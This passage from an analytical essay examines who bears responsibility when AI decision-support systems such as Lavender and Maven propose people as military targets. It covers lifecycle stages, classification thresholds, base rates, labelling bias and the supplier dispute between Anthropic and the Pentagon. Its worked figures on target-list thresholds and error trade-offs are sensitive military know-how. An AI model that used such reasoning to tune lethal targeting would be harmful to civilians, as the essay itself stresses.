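| 2. Research and development | What data it learns from and what its screen shows | Researchers and developers | Where the data came from and whom they leave out | Data sources, known gaps and faults |
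| 3. Procurement | Whether to buy it and on what terms | Procurement officials | The supplier's claims and any tests the supplier allows | The claims, and the army's rights to test and inspect |
| 4. Testing | Whether it works well enough | Engineers, lawyers and trial users | How often it fails in test conditions, and on whom | Pass marks, all results and who released it |
| 5. Training | Who is ready to use it, and at what workload | Training officials | How many planted mistakes trainees catch | Each user's training and results |
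| 6. Political and strategic considerations | Whether to use it in this conflict | Ministers and senior commanders | How far this war differs from the tests | Authorisation, conditions and an expiry date |
| 7. Operational command | Rules, staffing and pace | The operation's commander | Test results, staff numbers and early errors | Orders and staffing plans |
| 8. Tactical employment | Whether to accept a proposal | Operators and the commander of the strike | Whatever the screen, the file and the time allow | What they saw, what they decided and when |
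| 9. Review | Whether to keep, change or withdraw it | Reviewers, commanders and developers | Results of strikes and reported errors | Findings, who received them and what changed |

People at the top of the table have the most freedom to change the system but know nothing about the individuals it will propose as targets. Those near the bottom may know a good deal about one individual, but they have to use the system as it is. No stage combines that freedom with that knowledge, so an army needs a way to pass knowledge from one stage to the next.

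Some of the earliest choices look technical but determine how much a person can do later. *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* (Assaad and Hepworth, 2025) gives an example of AI-enabled command and control in which the software takes no further action if the commander makes no decision. A designer could have chosen the opposite default, so that the software proceeded unless the commander objected. An overworked commander would then approve strikes by failing to reach them in the queue. Whoever chose that default would have had months to think about it and could hardly claim not to have foreseen tired commanders.

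In *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues (2026) begin even earlier, by asking whether to use such a system at all. An army that starts by asking how to use it responsibly has already decided to use it.

Testers know more than planners, but may know less than a good result suggests. Suppose a test includes 30 ambulance drivers and the software flags none of them as fighters. Software that wrongly flags nearly one ambulance driver in ten would still get that result about one time in twenty. If the test includes no ambulance drivers, testers learn nothing about how the software classifies them, however large the test is. Testers can't be expected to think of every group, but rescue workers and medics are obvious ones to include in a war.

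Procurement comes before testing, so an official who has already spent the money has a strong reason to want the system to pass. But the framework lets stages overlap, so an army can make payment depend on the test results. The AutoPractices Project also advises governments to run independent tests rather than rely on a supplier's.

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, has urged the Pentagon to adopt the same nine stages. In *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, Shanahan (2025) would forbid forces from using any advanced AI system for the first time in combat, and have them try it in exercises beforehand. Early Maven would have had trouble meeting that rule, because the Pentagon sent it to war zones eight months after setting up the project, while it was still unreliable. Shanahan also wants the Pentagon to "embrace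 field to learn principles", meaning that it should put systems into service and improve them there. The two aims are compatible if the learning happens on a training range, but in a war, the mistakes that forces learn from can harm people near the targets.

Dorsey and colleagues think documentation may be one of the most important tools for governing military AI, but they warn that a list of stages can turn into a box-ticking exercise. Writing down the pass mark before the test is one safeguard. If a team decides in March to reject software that flags more than one medic in a hundred, then in June releases software that flags four, an inquiry can ask who changed the standard and why. A file containing only the June results and a signature would show little more than that the team held a test.

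### Human readiness levels

Conn and Bode emphasize the first stage and training. It is fair to hold operators responsible for their decisions only if someone has taught them what the system does badly and given them information at a speed they can follow. Otherwise, Conn and Bode think it may be unreasonable to blame the operator or even the commander, and responsibility may belong to people at earlier stages.

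One proposal is to use human readiness levels, which rate from 1 to 9 how far a project has gone in showing that people can use a technology for its purpose. *Understanding Human Readiness Levels*, by Salazar, See and colleagues, presents them as a companion to the technology readiness levels that engineers use to rate how mature a machine is. At the lower levels, researchers study what users need and can manage. At higher levels, users try prototypes in simulations, and at the top, staff monitor how people perform with the finished system in real operations. A project could score 8 for technology readiness but only 3 for human readiness, and a manager who sent it to the field anyway would leave a record of that decision.

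Technologies other than AI also need such a scale. Johns Hopkins APL, a laboratory where one of the scale's developers works, describes an Army technology that was not ready for human use because its designers had given too little thought to what soldiers could carry, remember and do. Congress told the Pentagon to consider the standard and to report the human readiness levels of all major programmes, according to *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025), an announcement by HFES, the professional society that had campaigned for the change. In August 2025, the Pentagon announced that it had adopted the standard (*DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels*, 2025). The reporting requirement may not cover software that an army buys outside a major programme.

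The scale mainly records whether a project has carried out the right evaluations, so its value depends on what the evaluators tested. If they watched reviewers like Lieutenant Hale handle 12 proposals a shift, a commander could learn nothing from a high score about how she would cope with 120. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) also concedes that ratings of human readiness can be subjective. It suggests requiring at least a minimal level before first deployment and raising it during early use. That may be sensible for software that schedules repairs, but software that proposes people to kill should meet a much higher standard before anyone relies on it. Conn and Bode go too far in calling the scale proven. The early research they cite suggests that it makes projects pay more attention to users, but that doesn't show that it reduces mistaken strikes.

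### Policy knots and the people in the middle

Their other proposal borrows the idea of a *policy knot* from research on computing. Policy, design and practice shape one another over time, so people who settle them separately tend to get results that none of them wanted.

Suppose an army requires two independent sources before a reviewer approves a person as a target. The designers, who have never seen the rule, give the form two boxes marked "source" and no way to show where each source came from. Busy reviewers enter the software's score in one box and, in the other, a report the software used to calculate that score. The lawyers have written a sound rule, the form works and the reviewers fill in every box, but the army is approving targets on a single source. If the lawyers, designers and reviewers had met while the form was still a sketch, a reviewer would probably have spotted the problem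 within minutes.

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) uses the term *integrators* for the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation, tell developers what users need and teach users what the output means. Nobody notices integrators when they do the job well, and people tend to overlook them even when things go wrong, blaming a design fault or a user error instead.

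Müller and colleagues give one example that doesn't involve AI. In 1942 American codebreakers suspected that the letters "AF" in Japanese naval messages stood for Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. They had a false report broadcast that Midway was short of water, and the Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. Müller and colleagues blame poor integration, since better training would have led the code's users to vary their codewords.

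They write about AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war. The integrator of a targeting system seems to have less excuse by comparison. A country rarely decides on war, faces a different enemy each time, and can never find out what would have happened otherwise, whereas a targeting staff makes thousands of decisions and can often establish afterwards whether a building was a school. An integrator who connects a list of protected sites to a live map can also ask how old the entries are and make the screen show their dates.

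Integrators often lack power. Müller and colleagues point out that senior users can overrule them, or dismiss those who work as outside consultants, and that people in weak positions tend to keep quiet. They recommend compulsory training, clear standards for the role, and contracts that reflect its importance. Without protections like these, an integrator who has reported a danger to someone able to act on it has probably done all that can fairly be asked. An integrator who saw the danger and said nothing is in much the same position as Pell.

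### The supplier's say

Companies that supply AI models also know things that their users do not, and in 2026 Anthropic fought the US government over how much say that knowledge should give it. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier's products from defence work.

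In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither decision settles who should be held responsible for a mistaken strike.

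Anthropic's position implies that a supplier keeps some responsibility for uses it can foresee, and so must be able to rule some of them out. The supplier is then also responsible for where it draws the line. Anthropic's line on autonomous weapons would not have kept Claude out of Maven, because people approve the targets there. If a supplier permits that use, it must tell the military frankly how the model fails at it. It also needs to hear what happened afterwards. Amodei said he did not know what part Claude had played at Minab, which suggests that Anthropic had not heard. Without that information, a supplier can't correct a fault or judge whether it drew the line in the right place.

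The government holds that decisions about the use of force belong to the state. The democratic case for this is serious. Voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, whereas a company that could withdraw or alter a model in the middle of a war would have great power and answer mainly to its owners. But a government that insists on making the whole decision also takes full responsibility for the use. If a permitted use goes wrong, the government can blame the supplier for hiding a defect, but not for failing to impose a limit that the government had refused. It also needs its own testers, who understand the model well enough not to rely on the supplier's judgement.

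The dispute matters for other suppliers too, because it is fair to hold a person or company responsible for a choice only if they were reasonably free to choose otherwise. If the California court is right, the government punished a supplier for saying no. The appeals court's majority saw the government's action as a response to a security risk. A smaller company deciding whether to object to a contract may notice mainly the consequences this supplier faced after objecting.

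### Many hands

The list of people with some responsibility is now long, which raises an objection philosophers call the problem of many hands. When dozens of people each contribute a little to a death, it may be impossible to say that any of them is to blame.

Part of the problem is evidence, because an outsider cannot tell who knew what, and each person can point to someone else. Good records would largely solve this. They would show that Pell found the fault and left it out, and having many colleagues would not excuse him.

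Records cannot solve the harder problem, which arises when everyone has behaved reasonably. Suppose five teams work on a system, and each lets through a flaw that puts the wrong people on the target list. Each flaw accounts for 2 per cent of the names, and each team has good reason to think that tolerable. If the flaws affect different people, 10 per cent of the names are wrong. No team accepted an error rate that high, and perhaps none would have.

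A common answer is to put one named person in charge of each stage, with the power to refuse to pass the system on. Conn and Bode want someone answerable at every stage, and British defence guidance, *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*, also calls for clearly defined accountability and "risk ownership". The trade association techUK (2026) argues that accountability has to be part of a system's design, with clear decision rights, evidence that auditors can check, and control points that still work under stress. The power to refuse matters because it makes passing the system on a decision by the named person, who would otherwise have only a vague share in the process.

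Suppose the army buying Pell's software had required its head of testing, Captain Tolley, to sign for it before release. She includes 30 ambulance drivers in the test, the software flags four of them as fighters, and she refuses to sign. Pell's silence no longer matters much, because she has found the fault without him. But her general wants the software for an offensive next week. If he can replace her with someone who will sign the same afternoon, her power to refuse achieves little. If she has one day to test a system that needs a month, requiring her signature only gives the army someone to blame for faults she had no time to find.

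A better rule would let the general overrule her only in writing, under his own name and with her results attached. A captain should not always have the last word, because urgent needs arise in war. But the general would then be responsible for the release, and he could not later say that nobody told him about the four drivers.

Naming a gatekeeper for each of the five teams is not enough, because each gatekeeper might approve a flaw of 2 per cent. Someone must also be responsible for the combined effect of those flaws, and that person needs to see every team's results and test the assembled system. Assaad and Hepworth note that a component can work alone and fail once engineers combine it with others. The development stage may also have no gatekeeper, because the engineers who built a general-purpose language model may never have considered targeting. The first people who can refuse are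 then the managers who decide whether to sell it to an army and the officials who decide whether to buy it.

Tolley's signature covers only the version and settings she tested. The AutoPractices Project recommends retesting after updates. A commander who later lowers the threshold should have to sign for that change.

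## Which decisions determine who is put forward as a target?

An officer can lower a threshold in seconds and put hundreds more people on a target list. Several other decisions also shape the list before an operator sees it. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates them into stages. Someone decides which class of people or objects is lawful to attack, how staff will recognise its members, which features they will look for, and how close a match must be. Software and an operator then classify each person, and staff must then identify and locate the people on the resulting list.

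A mistake at any of these stages can kill a civilian, even if the others are done well. Wolf therefore argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every stage, not only when an operator reviews a name. Suppose analysts carefully establish that a factory makes weapons, but a commander then orders pilots to bomb from so high that they cannot tell it from nearby civilian factories. If the duty ended with the analysts, the commander could lawfully undo their work, which would defeat the rule's purpose of protecting civilians.

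### Who counts as a member

Political leaders and senior commanders, with advice from lawyers, decide whom their forces may attack. They can name one person or a whole class, such as all members of an armed group. Software seems to play little part in this decision, and Wolf finds no sign in the press reports that Lavender had any role in it.

Lawyers disagree about which members of an armed group are lawful targets. Many states, and Schmitt and Schauss (2019) in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, hold that all members are, except medical and religious staff. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that only members with a continuous combat function are. The group's accountant is therefore a lawful target on the first view but a civilian on the second.

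If leaders define the class of targets too broadly, civilians will die even when every later stage works perfectly. Software tests will not reveal the problem, because a tester using the same definition will count a civilian who fits it, such as an accountant, as a correct result. Some of the 90 per cent of Lavender's list reported as accurate could be mistakes of this kind.

### Choosing a method

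Commanders and their planners next choose how to identify members of the class. Soldiers can judge the people they meet, analysts can work through files, or software can propose names for analysts to check. If analysts working without software made fewer mistakes but reviewed fewer names, a commander would have to weigh the civilian lives saved against the fighters missed.

Targeting without AI is not necessarily more accurate. Just Security describes an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal of more than 100 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. They found that one strike in five killed civilians, in many cases apparently because of flawed or outdated intelligence that confused civilians with fighters.

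Michael Schmitt, writing alone in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), goes further. He argues that Gospel and Lavender bring together intelligence that an analyst might miss, so failing to use such tools could sometimes breach the duty to take precautions. But he describes a method in which analysts can open the raw intelligence and add their own information, a more senior officer reviews their conclusion, and a separate planning cell decides whether to attack. The soldiers who spoke to +972 Magazine described much weaker checks on the same software. A commander comparing methods has to consider how people will actually use the software, because the result depends only partly on its accuracy.

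### Determinative and proxy features

Some features make a person a lawful target. Wolf calls these features *legally determinative*. For example, if someone is a lawful target because he carries munitions for an armed group, a video of him loading its rockets onto a truck shows the conduct that makes him one. Software that looks for such features can still make errors, such as mistaking drainpipes for rockets.

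A *proxy feature* is an observable sign that tends to go with the determinative feature, such as frequent changes of phone. Changing phones doesn't make anyone a lawful target, but it may be evidence that someone belongs to a group whose members are lawful targets. Even a uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are lawful targets as members of the enemy's armed forces, whatever they wear. In a war between regular armies, uniforms match membership so closely that attackers can practically ignore the exceptions. Fighters who hide among civilians try to avoid giving any sign that reliable.

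Developers and intelligence analysts usually choose the proxies, or the examples from which the software learns them. Civilians come to harm at this stage because they do some of the same things as fighters. In 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA) was testing software that searched the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan for anyone who behaved like a courier for al-Qaeda's leaders. According to the agency's slides, which The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015), one of the highest scorers worked for the broadcaster Al Jazeera. A reporter who covers militants presumably travels to many of the places their couriers do.

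The training examples can also cause the software to make mistakes. Wolf imagines training data in which most of the fighters belong to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another. The software may then learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter. If an army later uses it where civilians belong to the same ethnic group as the fighters, the software may wrongly flag many civilians as fighters.

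### Why many weak signs never add up to certainty

No single sign is enough to identify a fighter who dresses and lives like a civilian, so software combines many signs. In an example Wolf gives, 90 per cent of the people who show all ten weak signs belong to the armed group. If one sign is missing, the figure might fall to 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which, and if two are missing it might be 70 per cent. Some signs count strongly against membership. If the group has almost no women, learning that a person is female could cut the probability from 90 to 0.1 per cent.

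Adding signs can raise the probability that someone is a militant, but not to 100 per cent as long as some civilian might show the same combination. The signs may also have a common cause, in which case a program that treats them as separate evidence counts the same event more than once. For example, a man who loses his home to bombing may, within a week, change his address, replace his phone and join a WhatsApp group of displaced neighbours, one of whom is a militant.

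A 90 per cent probability that a man is a member of an armed group means that nine in ten people with his combination of features are members, provided that the people whose data produced the figure resemble those now on the list. The figure describes that group rather than the man himself, who either is a member or isn't. Lavender's reported scores of 1 to 100 may not be probabilities at all. A score of 90 is a 90 per cent probability only if someone has checked that about nine in ten people with that score are militants.

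### Setting the threshold

The software gives only a probability, so someone must decide how high it has to be for a person to be put on the list. Demanding a perfect match keeps most civilians off the list but misses fighters who don't change their phones or addresses. Wolf illustrates this with a strict threshold at which 99 per cent of the people flagged are real members of the group, but half of the members go undetected.

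In an invented example, an armed group has 1,000 members. The strict threshold works as Wolf supposes, while a looser one finds 800 members, but one in ten people on its list is not a member. A reviewer then checks every name and catches 30 per cent of the mistakes without rejecting any real members.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real members flagged | 500 | 800 |
| Real members missed | 500 | 200 |
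| Civilians flagged | about 5 | about 89 |
| Total flagged | about 505 | about 889 |
| Share wrongly flagged | 1% | 10% |
| Civilians left after review | 3 or 4 | about 62 |

The *share wrongly flagged* is the fraction of people on the list who are not lawful targets. Wolf calls it the "rate of false positives", but statisticians normally use that term for the fraction of all civilians whom the software flags.

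The commander adds about 84 civilians to the list by choosing the looser threshold, and the reviewer removes about 27. To get back down to five, the reviewer would have to catch 94 per cent of the mistakes. In this example, the commander has more control than the reviewer over how many civilians would be attacked, though the reviewer's decision still matters a great deal to each of the 27 taken off the list.

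The average error rate of 10 per cent is also lower than the rate among the people whom the looser threshold adds. Of these 384 people, 300 are members and 84 are civilians, so 22 per cent of the additions are wrong. An officer who approves an attack on one of them cannot claim odds of nine to one that he is a fighter, because the odds for these people are less than four to one. If her screen shows his score, she can tell that he was added by the looser threshold.

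The NSA's analysts faced the same choice. They wrote in their slides that the software could find couriers with very few false alarms "if we're allowed to miss half of them". At that setting, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of other people. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that this comes to about 99,000 people across 55 million records. With more training data, the analysts cut the figure to 0.008 per cent, or about 4,400 people. But they had only seven known couriers to test with, so "half of them" meant three or four people. The slides report a test of detection and do not show that anyone was attacked because of a score.

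### Do stricter thresholds let fighters escape?

A commander can fairly object that the strict threshold misses 300 fighters whom the looser one would have found, and that some of them will later kill her soldiers or civilians on her side. The law lets her take this into account. Wolf counts missed fighters among the military disadvantages that help determine whether a precaution is feasible.

The objection is strongest when the target is important. Schmitt and Schauss argue that the more valuable a target is, the more doubt an attacker may accept. They express this as a formula, which for an attack on one person comes down roughly to

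p × V > (1 − p) × H

where p is the probability that the person is a lawful target, V is the military value of killing him if he is, and H is the harm done by killing him if he is a civilian. If V and H are equal, p must be above one half. If the suspect is a minor fighter and V is only a ninth of H, p must be above 90 per cent.

Schmitt and Schauss stress that nobody should use the formula as a calculator, but they draw the same conclusion in words: a degree of doubt that is acceptable when an attack would disrupt the enemy's command might rule out an attack on a lower-level fighter. Lavender's list reportedly reached 37,000 names, and a list that long cannot consist mostly of leaders. Their argument for flexibility therefore supports a strict threshold for most of the people on it.

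At the other extreme, if killing a top commander is worth nine times H, the formula requires a probability of just over 10 per cent, so soldiers could kill a man who is almost certainly a civilian. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) rejects this kind of balancing for that reason. He argues that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent a death, and that soldiers must at least reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. In his view, they need conclusive reason to believe this before killing someone who poses no immediate threat, except in rare cases.

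*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) proposes a lower standard of evidence, which requires only that the target is more likely than not to be a combatant. It argues that raising the standard further to reflect the moral difference between killing and letting die would count that difference twice. On this view, an officer could attack most of the 384 people added by the looser threshold, since 78 per cent of them are fighters. Haque would rarely allow her to attack them at home, where they pose no immediate threat.

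States have not settled how certain an attacker must be that a person is a lawful target. Britain's military manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial", and American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq had to have "reasonable certainty", but neither standard sets a numerical threshold.

Before any review, the looser threshold leads to attacks on 84 more civilians and 300 more fighters. If we count only lives and ignore the difference between killing and letting die, it breaks even only when those 300 fighters would otherwise have killed at least 84 people whom the army could not have protected in another way. They might well do so in an intense war. But soldiers can still attack unlisted fighters in combat, and new evidence may raise those fighters' scores.

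The commander can also do better than either threshold by treating a score between them as a reason to investigate, and approving no attack on that score alone. Spending two hours on each of the 384 people would take 768 hours, or just under four days for 20 analysts working ten hours a day. If the analysts confirmed 200 of the fighters and mistook ten civilians for fighters, the list would contain 700 fighters and 15 civilians. This would take too long against a rocket crew about to fire, but the army can usually wait four days to attack a man it expects to find at home every night.

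A commander could not defend an indiscriminate attack by pointing to the fighters she would otherwise have missed, because the law forbids such attacks outright. Sylvia warns in a 2025 yearbook article for IEMed, a Mediterranean policy institute, that a low threshold could make a campaign "effectively indiscriminate". Wolf similarly says that using the method may amount to an indiscriminate attack if the share wrongly flagged is extremely high and operators do not correct it.

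### Measuring mistakes before anyone relies on the list

A commander cannot weigh any of this without knowing how many mistakes each threshold produces. When an army uses proxy features, Wolf treats measuring the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly as the precaution on which the others depend. Suppose engineers could halve that share by delaying the software for a month. On a list of 1,000 names, the delay would keep 100 civilians off if 20% of the names were wrong, but only five if 1% were wrong. The delay might be legally required in the first case and not in the second, and an army cannot tell which case it is in unless it has measured its mistakes.

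The usual way to measure the share is to check a sample of names by hand. The checkers need evidence that the software did not use, because consulting the same phone records will tend to make them repeat its mistakes. They also need a large enough sample. If they find ten mistakes among 100 names, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per cent, or between about 44 and 160 civilians on the looser list of 889 people.

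The sample must also be drawn at the threshold the unit will use, because a test at the strict threshold would provide almost no information about the 384 people whom the looser one adds. The result goes out of date as people move house, lose their phones or learn what the other side is looking for. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of any process for correcting Lavender's model while it was in use.

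A commander who lowers the threshold without asking for these measurements is to blame for her ignorance. If she asks and her staff give her a false figure, much of the blame shifts to them.

### What a reviewer can add

At the classification stage, the software compares each person's data with the chosen features, and an operator accepts or rejects the result. A malfunction can cause a civilian to be flagged, for instance if the software attaches one man's calls to another man's record. The civilian then depends on the operator to notice, as do the civilians whom earlier decisions put on the list. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that software which nominates targets lets people offload the decision about who may die, and that the way the software presents a proposal can make them more likely to accept it.

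Operators can catch mistakes in two ways, according to Wolf. They can review the data the software used and ask whether the proposal seems right, or they can use information the software never had. Reviewing the same data is difficult when a score combines dozens of features and there is little time. How much other information helps depends on what it is. Checking that a target is male, as Israeli operators reportedly did, adds nothing if the software already used sex as a feature.

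Suppose that 50 of the 89 civilians on the looser list work for the rescue and health services, and that the reviewers receive those services' staff lists. Comparing the names would take little time and catch 56 per cent of the mistakes, leaving 39 civilians on the list instead of 62. Reviewers can do this only if someone more senior obtains the staff lists, so commanders also partly determine how many mistakes reviewers catch.

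The best evidence that such information helps comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which teams of social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For some families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that software had calculated from past welfare records. They also had the caller's new allegation, which the score did not include. Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury. The teams did not simply follow the scores, and their notes suggest that the software freed them to think about recent changes in the family.

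The comparison with targeting is limited because a social worker who picks the wrong family sends an investigator, who can then discover the mistake. Each case was also discussed by about five people, who were free to disagree with the score. An army that wanted similar results would have to copy those conditions as well as the software.

Even good information is useless if it cannot change the decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) shows this with five radiologists, 500 chest X-rays and a program that estimated the probability of disease. It examines the cases in which a radiologist and the program disagreed most. When the rule was to act on any probability above one half, the radiologist's opinion had no value for the decision in 11 per cent of those cases. When the rule required a probability above five-sixths, that share rose to 97 per cent.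 The radiologists knew just as much under both rules, but under the stricter one their opinions hardly ever moved the estimate across the threshold.

Similarly, the officer who writes the rule for rejecting a name decides how much a targeting reviewer's knowledge can affect who stays on the list. If she may reject a man only when she can prove that he is a civilian, she can't reject him over a doubt about his phone records, however well founded it is. If the rule requires a second, independent source for an attack, the lack of one is enough to take him off the list.

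Reviewers also need time to gather information. In *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), Elliot suggests that the recommendations of Gospel and Lavender could have been a useful start if Israel had employed enough analysts to do further work on each one. If each name took two hours, 37,000 names would take 74,000 hours, or about two months with 50 analysts on duty around the clock.

### Finding the right person

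Once a name is on the list, staff have to find the person it belongs to. In older kinds of operation, soldiers usually need to make only one judgement about a person. They either classify him as a member of a group they may attack, without needing his name, or identify him as a particular leader whose membership is already established. When software has compiled the list from data, staff must correctly classify someone they may never have seen and then correctly identify him. Wolf notes that NATO and American targeting procedures do not yet reflect this distinction.

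Intelligence staff choose how to identify and locate people, which involves the same trade-offs. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) examines facial recognition, which needs its own threshold for how closely two faces must match. A phone is only a proxy for its owner, so if a man gives his old phone to his son, software that tracks it will show the father at home when only the son is there. It is not publicly known whether Where's Daddy only located people or also helped confirm who they were.

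In the invented example, suppose that staff find the wrong person one time in 20, and that this person is always a civilian. After review, the looser list has 800 fighters and 62 civilians. About 40 of the attacks meant for fighters would hit civilians instead, raising the number of civilians attacked from 62 to about 102. With the strict threshold, the number would rise from three or four to about 28, and nearly all of those deaths would come from finding the wrong person. A drone crew that checked each man's face before the strike could prevent most of them. The check could not save the three or four civilians who were on the list by mistake, because their faces would match the ones the crew expected.

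## What must an operator know about the data and the people it describes?

A drone crew can confirm from a man's face that he is the person on the list, but the operator who reviews his name usually has to judge whether he belongs on it. To do that, she needs to know how engineers trained and tested the software, how closely his case resembles the ones they used, and what his behaviour means where he lives.

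Lieutenant Hale, who had five minutes for each name, knew almost none of this. Her screen showed a score but not which kinds of people the software tended to misclassify, and nobody had told her whether frequent changes of phone were unusual in that town. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that armies should balance their enthusiasm for such software with an understanding of its capabilities and limits. It is hard to say how much of that understanding one reviewer can apply throughout a ten-hour shift, and who should supply the rest.

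### Who labelled the examples, and who is missing from them

Software that learns from examples usually needs people to label them first. Labelling a photograph of a tank is easy, but the label "militant" records an analyst's conclusion, possibly drawn from phone records like those the software will use. If the analyst was wrong, the software learns the mistake, and a test that relies on the same labels will not reveal it.

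Engineers can easily check for some labelling errors by having two people label the same data separately. Suppose they each label 200 video clips as showing an armed or an unarmed man, and they disagree about 30. One of them must be wrong each time, so at least 7.5 per cent of their 400 labels are wrong. The labels they agree on may also be wrong, because two people who share a false assumption will make the same mistakes. SIPRI's August 2025 report *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* recommends that armies tell operators how people labelled the data, whom it represented and how the system performed in tests.

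Training data may include few or no examples of some people. If few of the images show wheelchair users, software that counts the civilians near a target may miss them. If the software treats phone activity as a sign that people are present, a poor neighbourhood with few phones may look empty. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) distinguishes such failures from cases in which software mistakes a civilian for a threat. Someone reviewing a list of names has some chance of catching a mistaken threat, but almost no chance of noticing a civilian the software never detected, because that person does not appear on the screen.

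Intelligence agencies widen the gap by collecting information mostly about the enemy. *Fixing Intel* (Flynn, Pottinger and Batchelor, 2010) complained that American intelligence in Afghanistan had focused so heavily on insurgents that it could not answer basic questions about the population. An archive collected this way may hold thousands of hours of video of suspected bomb-makers and very little about how a farmer spends his week. Software trained on it would have many examples of how fighters use their phones, but few showing whether other people use theirs the same way.

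Blanchard and Bruun (2024) point out in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* that accurate records can also mislead if an army has watched some places more than others. In an invented example, two districts of the same size each have 100 fighters. Because the army has flown far more drones over the northern district, it has identified 60 fighters there and 20 in the south. Software trained on those records will treat a northern address as a sign of being a fighter. If commanders then send more drones north, they will find more fighters there, and the next version will give the address more weight. Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, describe a similar loop in which suspicion of one neighbourhood reinforces itself until someone corrects it.

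Records also go out of date, and US officials say this had happened to the intelligence behind the Minab strike. It happens faster in war because people's circumstances and behaviour change. SIPRI's report cites figures showing that people with disabilities make up about 16 per cent of a population in peacetime and up to 30 per cent during a conflict. Families move in with relatives, men drive at odd hours to find fuel, and several households may share one phone. Software trained on the previous year's data could treat many of these changes as suspicious.

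Most of these warnings are based on reasoning about what could go wrong. SIPRI's researchers drew on published work, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. Bode and Bhila offer no measurements of a military system either. Outsiders can hardly measure these systems themselves, because armies keep the data secret.

The best measurements come from civilian software. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified people as male or female from photographs. One was right about 88 per cent of the time overall, but it misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men and about 35 per cent of darker-skinned women. Those percentages do not apply to Lavender or Maven, but they show how large a difference in error rates between groups one overall figure can hide.

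### Why one accuracy figure says little about one person

Even if software worked equally well for every group, an operator could not judge its list without knowing the *base rate*, the fraction of a population who are lawful targets. In an invented city of 100,000 people, 2 per cent belong to an armed group whose members are all lawful targets. The software finds 90 per cent of them. It has a *false-positive rate* of 1 per cent, meaning that it flags one civilian in every hundred. It therefore flags 1,800 members and 980 of the 98,000 civilians, so about 35 per cent of the people on its list are civilians.

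The army then uses the same software and threshold in a city of the same size where only 0.5 per cent of people are members.

| | City with 2% members | City with 0.5% members |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 2,000 | 500 |
| Members flagged | 1,800 | 450 |
| Civilians flagged | 980 | 995 |
| Share wrongly flagged | 35% | 69% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.8% | 99.0% |

Overall accuracy is the share of the 100,000 people whom the software classifies correctly. It is slightly higher in the city where more than two-thirds of the list is wrong, because nearly everyone there is a civilian and the software clears nearly all of them. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99.5 per cent accurate in that city.

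An operator who moved from one city to the other would see the same kind of screen and the same range of scores. Unless someone told her the base rate, she could not know that the share of mistakes on her list had doubled.

Nobody can count the members of a secret organisation, so the base rate will be an estimate. If intelligence staff think that between 1 and 3 per cent of a city's people are members, the share of flagged people who are not members ranges from 52 per cent down to 26 per cent. This range is wide but still useful, because even if the base rate is 3 per cent, an operator who approved every name without further evidence would be wrong about one person in four.

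The false-positive rate is an average, and the rate for one group of civilians can be much higher. Bruun and Bo give the example of prepaid phone cards, which an army might treat as a sign of membership although migrant workers commonly use them. Suppose the first city's civilians include 2,000 migrant workers, and the software flags 400 of them, a rate of 20 per cent. It also flags 580 of the other 96,000 civilians, a rate of 0.6 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, and a test report could accurately give that figure. If another 40 migrant workers really are members and the software finds 36 of them, then 92 per cent of the migrant workers on the list are there by mistake, compared with 25 per cent of everyone else. An operator reviewing a migrant worker needs the 92 per cent figure, because the figure for the whole list, 35 per cent, would badly mislead her.

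### Is this case like the ones in the tests?

Test results apply to a new case only if that case resembles the ones tested. Blanchard and Bruun imagine a threat-detection tool trained on rural data and then used in a city. Such a mismatch can greatly reduce performance, judging by early Maven's poor results in new terrain.

An operator with a list of the conditions that testers covered could notice when current conditions differ in season, camera type or population density. She can't see other differences, because the software may depend on something in the data that nobody thought to record. Engineers can add a warning for inputs unlike the training data, but it may also miss some unfamiliar cases.

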